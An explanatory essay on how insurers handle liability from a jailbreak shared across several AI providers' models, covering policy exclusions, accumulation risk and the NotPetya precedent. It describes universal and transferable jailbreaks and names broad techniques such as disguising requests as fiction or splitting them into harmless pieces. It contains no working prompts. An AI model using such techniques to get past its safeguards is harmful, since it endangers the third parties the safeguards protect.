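# Insuring against a jailbreak that works on every AI provider at once

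## What is being insured, and why a shared exploit changes it

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to general-purpose AI models, with safeguards to make the models refuse to help with serious crimes such as writing ransomware or making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. When someone uses that help to hurt people, the victims may sue the company behind the model, and the company may ask an insurer to pay. Insurers would be familiar enough with one such suit over one model, but not with hundreds from a single cause.

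Suppose a jailbreak appears on a public forum on a Monday and works, with small changes, on the models of five companies. Over the next few days, unconnected people use it to write malware and attack hospitals and small businesses. The companies block the technique by the weekend. Over the following two years, all five face lawsuits that stem from the same jailbreak.

By mid-2026, researchers had demonstrated attacks that might hit most AI systems in a short window, but none had led to a major loss, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But lawsuits over AI are increasing. Trout and colleagues put the number that US consumers filed in 2025 at about 800, up 140 percent from the year before. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for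 Models Gone Rogue*, expected conflicts over who should pay.

### Who buys the cover, and what the insurer pays

A provider is a company that develops and serves a general-purpose AI model. A deployer is a business that uses a provider's model in its own product or operations, such as a bank that uses one to run its customer chat. Victims of misuse might sue either. Contracts between the two often settle in advance who bears the cost. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the broker found these contracts frequently limit the provider's liability and leave the deployer to pay. A jailbreak that works on a model may also work on products built on it, so one week of misuse could bring claims on far more policies than there are providers.

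Liability insurance covers what the policyholder must legally pay to others, usually including legal costs. The policyholder bears the first part of a loss, called the retention, and the insurer then pays up to a limit, set per event or per year. If a provider with a retention of $10 million and a limit of $50 million loses a case for $500 million, it pays the first $10 million, its insurer pays the next $50 million, and the provider owes the remaining $440 million. Those proportions are realistic, since Trout and colleagues describe current limits for AI risks in the tens of millions of dollars. A retention also works against moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

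Many of the policies that might have to pay never mention AI. Insurers call coverage silent when the policy neither names nor excludes a risk and nobody priced it. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) was in silent coverage as of March 2026. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in insurers replacing silent coverage with explicit terms. Those terms can be affirmative coverage, which names the risk and states when the insurer pays, or an exclusion, which removes the risk from the policy.

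*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found a small market selling affirmative coverage, while parts of the wider liability market added exclusions. The study relied mainly on public materials, so it is a better guide to what insurers advertise than to what they would pay on a given claim.

The silence is especially awkward for jailbreaks. Leung and colleagues ask whether an attacker who smuggles instructions into a model's input has gained "unauthorized access to a Computer System" under a cyber policy. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot may have a valid account and do nothing except type. *Chinese AI models discussed bioweapons after safety controls failed* (Rosanes, 2026) described such a case at Moonshot, a Chinese provider that stayed silent for six weeks after a jailbreak warning.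 The wording of cyber policies, and of the errors-and-omissions policies that technology firms buy, did not yet settle the questions this case raised.

Insurers worry more about accumulation risk than about a single difficult claim. Accumulation risk, which cyber insurers also call aggregation risk, is the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, spreads this risk but doesn't remove it, because a reinsurer that covers twenty insurers can receive claims from all twenty for the same event.

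### Universal jailbreaks and shared exploits

Security researchers use "universal jailbreak" to mean one that works across many forbidden requests on one model. It may not work on other models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a universal jailbreak as a method that very broadly bypasses one model's safeguards and unblocks a wide range of hacking capabilities, whereas a non-universal one elicits some information in specific circumstances. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time in at least one field of misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

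Neither definition mentions a second provider. A shared exploit is a jailbreak that works on the models of several providers at about the same time. A jailbreak can be universal without being shared, and vice versa. Timm and colleagues ran the same pool of attacks against four leading models and found many universal jailbreaks on two and none on the other two. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but these may have been different jailbreaks for each system. Jailbreaks do sometimes transfer between models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that success on a second model depends on how strong the jailbreak is on the first and how similarly the two models represent text internally.

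The second property matters more to an insurer. A jailbreak that unlocks every forbidden request on one provider's model could do terrible damage, but most claims would come from that provider and the businesses that use its model. Security researchers would call a jailbreak that unlocks only ransomware narrow, but if it worked on five providers' models, it could bring claims on all five providers' policies in the same week.

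The insurance literature does not always distinguish the two. Trout and colleagues list universal jailbreaks among the weaknesses that could disrupt or degrade all AI agents within a short time. Some universal jailbreaks may be able to do that, but the label "universal" is not evidence that they can. An insurer who treated every reported universal jailbreak as a threat to its whole portfolio would overestimate the risk.

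### How an outage differs

Outages are one kind of AI accumulation that cyber insurers already know well. On 20 October 2025, a failure in a single region of Amazon's cloud service took down platforms including Snapchat, Venmo and Coinbase. The relevant cover is contingent business interruption, which replaces income a policyholder loses when a supplier fails, usually only after a waiting period. In *Stress Testing the Cloud*, the risk-modelling firm CyberCube compared the 15 to 16 hours of disruption with typical waiting periods of 8 to 12 hours and judged the outage a moderate event for insurers. It could do so quickly because its software identifies which policyholders depend on which cloud provider, and because anyone can time when an outage begins and ends.

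A provider's model can go down in the same way. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, who also work at CyberCube, call such an outage "a new version of a familiar cyber risk exposure". They sort AI events into six families, and class outages as supply-chain failures but jailbreaking as an attack that exploits people and machines.

It makes sense to separate shared exploits from outages. In an outage, the model stops and the policyholder loses its own income, whereas a shared exploit harms a third party while the model keeps running, and a court decides the damages years later. It is also harder to tell who is exposed to a shared exploit. An outage affects the known customers of a piece of infrastructure, but a shared exploit is a technique, and its reach depends on how similar several companies' safeguards happen to be. Trout and colleagues point out that most application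 developers keep a backup with a second provider so that their products can keep running if the first one fails. That backup doesn't protect them against a jailbreak that works on both providers' models.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer to comply. Anthropic believed the order was a response to a jailbreak of Fable 5, which it considered narrow and minor. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, according to Laux and colleagues, and returned on 1 July with new guardrails. So an alleged jailbreak of one model, with no known victim, led to an outage of almost three weeks. If regulators responded to a shared exploit in the same way, several providers' models could become unavailable at once, and insurers would face interruption claims from deployers on top of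 the lawsuits.

### Why pooling needs independence

A company with a 2 percent annual chance of a ruinous lawsuit can't predict whether it will face one this year, but an insurer that covers a thousand such companies can expect about twenty suits a year. If the suits are independent, the actual number will fall between roughly 11 and 29 in nineteen years out of twenty, and the insurer can set its prices accordingly. Pooling doesn't change the expected loss per company, but it removes most of the year-to-year variation.

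How much scatter it removes depends on correlation. Suppose an insurer covers n equal risks. Each has the same expected annual loss and the same variance, σ², which is the average squared distance from that expected loss. Every pair of risks has the same correlation r, which is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total loss then has two parts. The separate variances add up to nσ², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a further rσ². To go from the total loss to the average loss per policy, divide this variance by n². The result simplifies to:

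variance of the average loss = σ² × ((1 − r)/n + r)

When r is 0, the variance is σ²/n, so each new policy makes the average steadier. When r is 1, the variance is σ² whatever the value of n, so the average over a thousand policies varies as much as a single policy. Even a correlation of 0.1 keeps the variance from falling below a tenth of σ², so a million such policies do no better than ten independent ones.

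This is why Leung and colleagues include independence of losses among their six conditions for an insurable risk. Providers would make a poor risk pool even if their losses were independent, because there are so few of them. Three account for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to the figure Trout and colleagues use.

### Ten providers and a bad year

Correlation between claims changes how bad an insurer's worst years are, but not its expected losses. In an example with invented figures, ten providers each have a 2 percent annual chance of a $500 million claim, and one insurer covers all ten in full. The expected total is 10 × 0.02 × $500 million, or $100 million a year, because expected losses add up whether or not the claims arrive together.

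Insurers must also survive years that are far worse than expected, so they hold risk capital, which is money beyond what they need for expected claims. Regulators often base the amount on the 1-in-200-year loss, the annual loss with a 0.5 percent chance of being exceeded. Because losses here come in multiples of $500 million, we use the smallest annual total with at most a 0.5 percent chance of being exceeded.

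If the ten risks are independent, the number of claims in a year follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k claims is the number of ways to choose k providers out of ten, times 0.02 to the power k, times 0.98 to the power 10 − k.

| Claims in the year | Total loss | Calculation | Probability | Chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.98¹⁰ | 81.71% | 18.29% |
| 1 | $500 million | 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ | 16.67% | 1.62% |
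| 2 | $1 billion | 45 × 0.02² × 0.98⁸ | 1.53% | 0.09% |
| 3 | $1.5 billion | 120 × 0.02³ × 0.98⁷ | 0.08% | under 0.01% |

The insurer's total losses exceed $500 million in 1.62 percent of years, which is more often than once in 200 years, but exceed $1 billion in only 0.09 percent. The 1-in-200-year loss is therefore $1 billion, or two claims.

Now suppose the risk is fully shared. In 98 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other two a shared exploit hits all ten providers at once and costs $5 billion. The yearly chance of that loss is 2 percent, which is above the 0.5 percent threshold for a 1-in-200-year loss, so the 1-in-200-year loss is the whole $5 billion. That is five times as much as before, although expected claims are the same. The insurer needs enough capital to cover the larger loss, and investors want a return on that capital, so the premium goes up.

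In most years neither insurer would pay a claim, and over time the shared risk would look safer. The insurer with independent risks pays a claim in about 18 years out of 100, and the insurer with the shared risk in only two. The chance of ten years without a claim is 82 percent in the shared case and 13 percent in the independent one, so a clean record should not reassure an insurer worried about shared exploits.

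Real risks presumably lie between these extremes, where a small change in the chance of a shared exploit can greatly change the 1-in-200-year loss. If each provider's annual risk stays at 2 percent, with 0.6 percentage points from a shared exploit and the rest from unrelated causes, the correlation between any two providers is only about 0.3. The 1-in-200-year loss is still $5 billion, because the shared event alone has more than a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year. Lowering the shared part to 0.4 points reduces that loss to $1 billion. No insurer could tell from experience whether the annual chance is 0.4 or 0.6 percent, because the event has never happened.

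### Four positions and four questions

People who have thought about this problem draw four different conclusions. Some want insurers to exclude the risk, because an insurer may be able to absorb one policyholder's very large loss but cannot readily price a provider's mistake that spreads "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many policyholders. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon made this argument about pricing in a remark that Leung and colleagues report. Others want private insurers to sell cover now, with low limits that rise as the insurers learn more. A third group wants providers to form an industry mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, with a government backstop that pays losses above a set amount. Sceptics think insurance will not make the models safer, however it is arranged.

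Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact. Does one jailbreak work on every provider, or do safeguards differ enough to contain it? Would misuse by a stranger produce valid claims against a provider or deployer, and would the policy's aggregation clause count those claims as one event or as hundreds? That clause decides how often the retention and the limit apply. Can insurers get a usable estimate of the worst year from a catastrophe model, which simulates many possible years? Would strong safeguards lower a provider's premium enough to cover the cost of building them?

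## The case for excluding the risk

Insurers have two reasons for taking AI out of their policies: AI losses could arrive together, and nobody has paid a premium for them.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's malfunctioning AI agent, but not a failure at an AI provider that causes a thousand losses at once. A thousand claims of $5 million each would total $5 billion, ten times the $500 million loss, although an insurer could easily absorb any one of them.

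Kalinich (2025), in *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, told a US Senate subcommittee that several AI exposures had too little loss history to underwrite confidently, including the misuse of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He said some insurers were therefore adding exclusions or low sublimits, which cap what a policy pays for one kind of loss. He was explaining the exclusions more than recommending them. His employer, Aon, earns its money by arranging insurance, and the same testimony supports new AI cover.

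The second reason is that insurers didn't price existing policies for this risk, so making them cover it is a question of fairness as much as solvency. An insurer that sold a software firm a liability policy in 2024 set the premium from past claims, which didn't include jailbreaks. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam of Verisk, which supplies insurers with data and standard policy wording, describes insurance as an exchange in which the insurer takes on an exposure for a premium and has to be willing to accept that exposure at that price. Some insurers doubt they could price the risk at all. Tom's Hardware reports that Mosaic, which sells specialist cover for software with AI features, has declined to insure large language models, calling them "a black box".

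These two reasons support different exclusions. An insurer concerned that losses arrive together needs to exclude only the losses that do. If its concern is that nobody priced the AI risk, it should exclude all AI losses, including the single $500 million claim that Kalinich thinks the industry could pay.

The difference is large in the earlier example of ten providers, where a shared exploit accounts for 0.6 percentage points of each provider's 2 percent annual risk. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and its 1-in-200-year loss is $5 billion. Excluding only the shared exploit cuts expected claims by 0.006 × $5 billion, or $30 million. The insurer still covers ten independent risks of about 1.4 percent each, and its 1-in-200-year loss falls to $1 billion. This narrow exclusion therefore removes 30 percent of the expected claims and 80 percent of the loss that determines the insurer's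 capital. A broad exclusion also removes the other $70 million, which is ordinary insurance business, yet the best-known AI exclusions are broad.

### What insurers have filed

WR Berkley, a large US commercial insurer, introduced what it called an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text. Berkley wrote it for policies covering directors and officers (suits against a company's managers), errors and omissions (suits over faulty professional or technical work) and fiduciary liability (suits over the handling of employee benefit plans). The exclusion removes coverage for any claim arising from the "use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". Its listed examples range from chatbot promises to breach of a duty concerning the "containment" of AI.

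On 23 November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude liabilities from AI tools such as chatbots and agents, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators it expected AI claims to increase. AIG also said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions at that point but wanted the option.

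Verisk's standard forms have probably mattered more than any single insurer's wording. Verisk's subsidiary, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), drafts the policy language that most US insurers build on. In January 2026, three optional AI exclusions became available for commercial general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims for injuring people or damaging property. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces all three. CG 40 47, the broadest, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work. The text of CG 35 08, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), matches PropertyCasualty360's account.

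According to National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*, Lam said Verisk had no specific risk scenarios in mind when it wrote the exclusion and wanted to give insurers flexibility over a new technology. The company had thought about accumulation, since an undated Verisk slide deck by Bragg and Scoblete, *Assessing the Liability Risks of Generative AI*, lists "potential systemic liability risk" as well as malicious prompts and bad actors. But the forms don't distinguish a systemic loss from an isolated one.

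Many insurers now have the right to use such exclusions. Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance to contractors, searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

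The figures don't fully support that headline. They count filings by state, so an insurer that files one form in thirty states would presumably appear thirty times. The forms are also optional, so an insurer can file one and attach it to every policy or to none. In July 2026 Lam did not know how many insurers were adopting them, and Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that the answer might not emerge until policies came up for renewal. Practice also varies by country. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers were moving to wording that expressly covers AI, while US insurers concentrated on exclusions. Insurance News' *Silent alarm* (2026) reports that the law firm Lander & Rogers saw insurers in Australia starting to close off silent coverage. At the end of 2026, US insurers can easily use the exclusions,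 but the share of policies that contain them is unknown.

### Reading CG 40 47 against a jailbreak claim

Suppose an attacker jailbreaks a chatbot and uses it to write ransomware. The ransomware shuts down a hospital's systems, and a patient dies because treatment comes too late. The family sues the model's provider, the software firm (a deployer) whose chatbot the attacker used, and the hospital, which had poor security and no AI. Assume for now that all three suits could succeed, and that each defendant has a general liability policy with CG 40 47 attached.

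The policy does not apply to "bodily injury" or "property damage" "arising out of" what the form calls "generative artificial intelligence".

The patient's death is bodily injury, so it meets the exclusion's requirement of "bodily injury" or "property damage". Standard general liability policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property, so they would not pay for the hospital's encrypted files even without an AI exclusion. Purely financial losses from a jailbreak would mostly lead to claims on cyber or errors-and-omissions policies, where Berkley's exclusion matters more than Verisk's. CG 40 47 therefore makes the most difference in the most serious cases, such as a poisoning or an attack with a pathogen.

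The form defines "generative artificial intelligence" as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Every provider's chatbot fits. The definition does not depend on who built the system, who was using it or whether the use was permitted, so a stranger's jailbreak of someone else's model still involves generative AI. A provider might argue that the exclusion does not apply because the fault lay in a separate filter meant to block dangerous requests, and a filter that only labels text creates no content. This argument would be weak, because a label could count as a "response" and the ransomware code came from the chatbot.

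*"Arising out of".* These words have to connect the death to the model, and most of the legal argument will be about them.

The family would accuse the provider of failing to prevent misuse. In the same batch of forms as the AI exclusions, ISO issued an assault and battery exclusion that extends to any act or omission "in connection with the prevention or suppression" of an assault, and to negligent hiring, training, supervision and monitoring. The AI exclusions, which PropertyCasualty360 sets out alongside it, contain nothing similar. A provider could therefore argue that ISO knew how to exclude a failure to prevent harm and chose not to do so for AI.

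Other insurers' wording would lead to different results. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI "by the insured". "In any way involving" is broader than the connecting words in CG 40 47, but "by the insured" narrows the exclusion, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the one using the model. The table applies three wordings to the family's suits, assuming that each appears in a policy that would otherwise cover them.

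| Wording | Suit against the provider | Suit against the deployer | Suit against the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47: injury "arising out of" generative AI | Very probably excluded | Probably excluded, unless part of the suit concerns something other than the chatbot | Arguable, if the insurer can show that the attacker used a model |
| Berkley: use, deployment or development "by any person or entity" | Excluded on several grounds | Excluded, since the list includes products "incorporating" AI | Arguable, because the attacker is a "person" who used AI |
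| Use of generative AI "by the insured" | Disputed: the provider runs the model, but the attacker gave the instructions | Probably excluded, since the deployer uses the model in its product | Covered |

The hospital's position is the strangest, because it could lose its cover if a criminal it had never dealt with wrote malware with a chatbot instead of by hand. As attackers come to use AI routinely, that reading would gradually remove cover for cyberattacks in general from any policy with broad AI wording. The argument for excluding the risk does not require such a broad exclusion, and insurers may not intend one.

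A provider whose whole business is developing AI would also have little reason to buy an errors-and-omissions policy with Berkley's wording, because a policy that excludes the development of AI would give it almost nothing. The broad exclusions probably matter more to deployers, who need liability insurance for many ordinary reasons and may accept an AI exclusion without studying it.

### The fight over "arising out of"

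Two established rules of interpretation conflict here. Courts tend to read the phrase "arising out of" broadly, and they tend to read exclusions narrowly.

New York's case law illustrates the first rule. In 2005 its highest court took "arising out of" to mean "originating from, incident to or having connection with" and required only some causal relationship, according to Barclay Damon's *The Court of Appeals Construes Arising out of Exclusion in Liability Policy* (2012). The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) concludes that even claims tangentially related to generative AI could fall within Verisk's exclusions.

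An older New York case, *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing* (1996), is closer to a jailbreak. A person assaulted in an apartment building sued the owner for negligence, and the owner's policy excluded claims "based on" assault and battery. The owner argued that the suit was based on its own negligence, not the assault. The court applied a "but-for" test and held that the exclusion applied because there would have been no suit without the assault. The case is a good precedent for an insurer if a jailbreaker is treated like the attacker, the model like the building, and a careless provider like the careless owner. It also weakens the argument from ISO's omission, because the exclusion in *Mount Vernon* did not mention a failure to prevent assaults either.

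Policyholders can counter with the rule that courts construe exclusions narrowly. Xerox relied on New York's version of that rule in a dispute with Travelers, and an appeals court held that an "arising out of" exclusion did not apply to the facts, as McGuireWoods (2025) reports. New York's highest court ruled in December 2025 that the same phrase means one thing in a contract's indemnity clause and another in insurance for additional policyholders, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works. That decision did not concern exclusions, but lawyers can use it to argue that the phrase's meaning depends on context.

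Policyholders will also say that a broad reading of an AI exclusion makes their cover illusory, because AI is now involved in nearly everything a business does. The law blog Policyholder Pulse raises this possibility and considers the outcome uncertain. *Bodily Injury Exclusion in E&O Policy Bars Coverage Under New York Law* describes a case in which a policyholder made a similar argument, that a broad reading of an exclusion would "eviscerate" its policy. The court, applying New York law, dismissed that as "consequentialist, policy-based reasoning" and applied the but-for test.

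The exclusion's wording may leave a provider with very little coverage. To win, the victims must show that the model's help contributed to the harm, which would also prove the causal link that the exclusion requires. If they can't show this, the provider has no judgment to pay. The provider could still argue that the attacker would have found the same code elsewhere, which might defeat a strict but-for test, but the same argument would also help it defeat the lawsuit.

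Deployers have more grounds for claiming coverage. The family might accuse the software firm of several failures, including some unrelated to AI, such as ignoring a warning from the hospital. An insurer may have to defend a suit that mixes AI and other allegations, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. That duty is valuable even if the insurer never pays damages, because legal fees can accumulate for years before anyone decides what caused the harm. An exclusion therefore won't fully protect an insurer from a shared exploit. If five hundred deployers it insures are sued in the same month, and each complaint includes even one plausible allegation outside the exclusion, the insurer may have to pay for five hundred defences.

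As of July 2026, no leading case had settled how courts would interpret the new forms. McMullin expected the first disputes to be over errors-and-omissions and directors-and-officers policies, because so many AI lawsuits concerned what companies had told their shareholders.

### What cyber insurers learned from NotPetya

Insurers have faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares silent AI coverage with "silent cyber", the hacking losses that ordinary property and liability policies covered without naming them.

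The NotPetya attack showed how much insurers can lose when their policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude cyberattacks. On 27 June 2017, attackers sent malware to companies in Ukraine through an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program. It spread automatically through corporate networks, scrambled files beyond recovery and reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, and in February 2018 the US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Property Claim Services, a unit of Verisk, estimated insured losses at more than $3 billion, about 90 percent of it from policies that were not cyber policies.

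Merck alone lost about $1.4 billion. The malware infected roughly 10,000 of its computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed on its property insurance policies, which had a total limit of $1.75 billion and covered "all risks" except those they listed. The policies did not exclude cyberattacks but did exclude loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Several insurers refused to pay under this exclusion, arguing that if Russia's military had launched the malware, its action was hostile.

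A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge reasoned that the exclusion's history and plain meaning pointed to the use of armed force, and noted that insurers had known for years about cyberattacks by states but had not changed the wording. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, with about $700 million still in dispute. It declined to extend a war exclusion to an attack that had started with a non-military accounting program. The state's supreme court agreed to hear the case, but the remaining insurers settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, shortly before the argument.

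The judge's remark about unchanged wording may matter for AI. Since January 2026, an insurer that writes general liability policies on ISO forms has been able to add a standard AI exclusion. If it leaves the exclusion off and later refuses a jailbreak claim under an older clause, the policyholder can ask why it didn't use the form. PropertyCasualty360 supports that argument by noting that adding any of the AI exclusions will generally reduce coverage, which implies that policies without them cover at least some AI losses.

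Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where many specialist insurers do business, dealt with the two problems separately. In July 2019 it told its insurers that every policy would have to state whether it covered cyber losses, starting with property insurance in January 2020. Insurers could choose to cover those losses or exclude them.

In August 2022 Lloyd's addressed the risk that one cyberattack could cause losses on many policies at once. From 31 March 2023, its insurers' new and renewed cyber policies had to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Policies also had to say how the parties would attribute an attack to a state, and whether they covered computers outside the affected country.

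The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers there, had published four model clauses in November 2021 and revised them in early 2023. The strictest original clause excluded every loss from a state's cyber operation. The most generous kept full cover for attacks below the threshold and for "bystanding cyber assets", meaning a policyholder's computers outside the crippled country. Under the original clauses, insurers relied mainly on the government of the country where the computers were located to say who was responsible. If that government stayed silent or took too long, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference, and it had to prove that the exclusion applied.

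Under the most generous clause, Merck's computers in New Jersey would probably still have been covered, even if a court had found that NotPetya crippled Ukraine. The Lloyd's approach also leaves insurers with a lot of accumulation risk, because the war exclusion would not apply if a criminal gang with no link to a government released an equally destructive worm.

### What a threshold clause for a shared exploit would have to define

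A clause that excluded only jailbreaks that hit many policies together would suit the accumulation argument much better than CG 40 47 does, because insurers would still pay for isolated ones. Chubb has moved in that direction by agreeing to cover certain AI incidents while excluding any event capable of causing "widespread" incidents at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware. If Chubb's policy follows that summary, the word "capable" might exclude a jailbreak that harmed only one provider's users but could have worked elsewhere, even if it led to only one claim.

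Drafting a better clause would be difficult. Imagine one that excludes all claims from a jailbreak once it has worked on the models of at least three providers within 14 days and caused more than $1 billion of harm. (The figures are invented.)

The clause would first have to define when two jailbreaks count as the same. NotPetya was a single piece of software, so investigators could compare copies of it. A jailbreak is often an idea, such as disguising a request as fiction or splitting it into harmless pieces, and each attacker words it differently. If "the same jailbreak" means identical text, attackers' small changes will keep almost every event below the threshold. If it means the same general method, many jailbreaks might count as a single event.

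The provider count and the time window also cause problems. If the jailbreak works on two providers' models on the same day and on a third provider's sixteen days later, nothing is excluded, although an insurer of all three faces nearly the same accumulated loss as it would if the gap had been ten days. The drafters would also have to decide whether a deployer's product counts separately from the model it runs on, and whether a freely downloadable model counts as a provider's when someone else runs it.

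Measuring the harm is harder still. An attack that shuts down a country's hospitals or banks is visible within days, but courts may take years to decide how much harm a shared exploit caused and which companies must pay. An insurer could settle the first fifty claims and then learn that the total had passed $1 billion and that it had therefore owed nothing. The clause would need a rule on whether the insurer could recover those payments. A threshold based on early signs, such as the number of providers that confirmed the jailbreak, could be applied sooner but would be a poor measure of the loss.

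Someone would also have to establish which jailbreak an attacker used and whether it was shared. The best evidence of what the attacker used is in the provider's logs, but the provider would lose its cover if the jailbreak was shared. It would therefore have a strong incentive to describe the incident as unique, while its insurer would look for similarities with other companies' incidents. Under the Lloyd's clauses, insurers could rely on governments to attribute attacks, but an AI clause would need a body that has access to several competitors' logs and whose findings they would all accept.

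Finally, the clause would make a provider's cover depend on its competitors' safeguards. The insurer would pay if a jailbreak worked only on that provider's model, but not if it also worked on two competitors' models. A careful provider could therefore lose its cover because its competitors were careless. An insurer could soften this by paying a reduced limit above the threshold, much as one of the original Lloyd's model clauses set lower limits for some state-backed attacks.

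### Who is left without cover

The obvious objection to excluding AI is that the losses still happen. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for a more nuanced approach (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that businesses may hesitate to use AI and calls on Congress to prepare a federal backstop.

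The timing is worse than it was for cyber, because businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO dealt with cyber risk in general liability policies. Rosanes found no "admitted" product (one sold under state-approved terms) to cover what the generative AI exclusions remove. Some new AI policies exist outside that system, but a small deployer may not know that it needs one until an insurer refuses its claim.

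Victims have the most to lose from an exclusion. A large provider may be able to pay a $50 million judgment without insurance, but a software firm with twenty employees probably can't. The family in the hospital example would then recover only what the firm owns. Contracts often limit the provider's liability and leave the deployer to pay, so an exclusion can put the whole loss on the company least able to pay it.

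Insurers reply that the alternative may be no policy at all. Lam told Insurance Journal that without exclusions to give them some stability, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". A business with an AI exclusion still has cover when a customer slips on its floor or its van hits a cyclist. On this view, the exclusion keeps the rest of the policy available. The business also learns from it that it needs separate AI cover, which was never clear under silent coverage. McMullin added that competition should limit how far insurers go. Aggressive exclusions make a policy harder to sell, and some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk.

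The reply is convincing about silent coverage, since a policyholder that believes it is covered and then spends more than five years in court, as Merck did, is not well protected either. The reply is less convincing about the breadth of the exclusions. Lam's warning about insurers withdrawing is a prediction, and correlated losses are the most likely to make them withdraw. An insurer could exclude those losses and still cover an isolated claim against one deployer, and certainly a claim against a hospital that had never used AI. But broad wording is much easier to write. An insurer that wants to limit its exposure at the next renewal can attach CG 40 47 immediately, whereas nobody has yet solved the drafting problems of a threshold clause.

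## The case for private cover with low limits that rise

An insurer that cannot yet write a good clause for shared exploits could still sell affirmative coverage with a low limit on each policy. If one jailbreak brought claims on many policies, the insurer would owe a modest sum on each. It could raise the limits once it knew more about which safeguards work.

In the earlier example of ten providers, a limit of $50 million each cuts the insurer's loss from a shared exploit from $5 billion to $500 million, about what Kalinich thinks the insurance industry could absorb. The providers or their victims bear the remaining $4.5 billion. The insurer's expected claims also fall, from $100 million a year to $10 million, so the bad year still costs fifty times the average year, because low limits don't make the losses less correlated. If the insurer later raises the limit to $500 million, it is exposed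 to the full $5 billion again.

Anyone arguing for rising limits has to explain what will be different by the time they rise. Trout and colleagues make the fullest attempt. They believe that by 2030 a large business could buy billions of dollars of affirmative coverage for AI agents through a coverage tower, a stack of policies in which each one starts to pay when the one below it runs out.

### What has to happen before limits rise

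Trout and colleagues put the highest limit on standalone AI policies at $50 million, citing products from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla and Munich Re. To reach $1 billion by 2030, the cover available to one business would have to more than double every year. Stacking policies in a tower makes that easier, since twenty policies of $50 million add up to $1 billion. But a tower only spreads one policyholder's loss among insurers. If the same twenty insurers take part in hundreds of towers, an exploit that hits all the policyholders brings each insurer hundreds of claims.

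The 2030 goal depends on insurers cooperating more than they usually do. They would have to pool incident data, agree on policy wording, and require customers to meet common safety standards. They would also have to make a profit at premiums customers will pay. Trout and colleagues say competition discourages insurers from cooperating, because a firm with its own data on a new risk can undercut its rivals.

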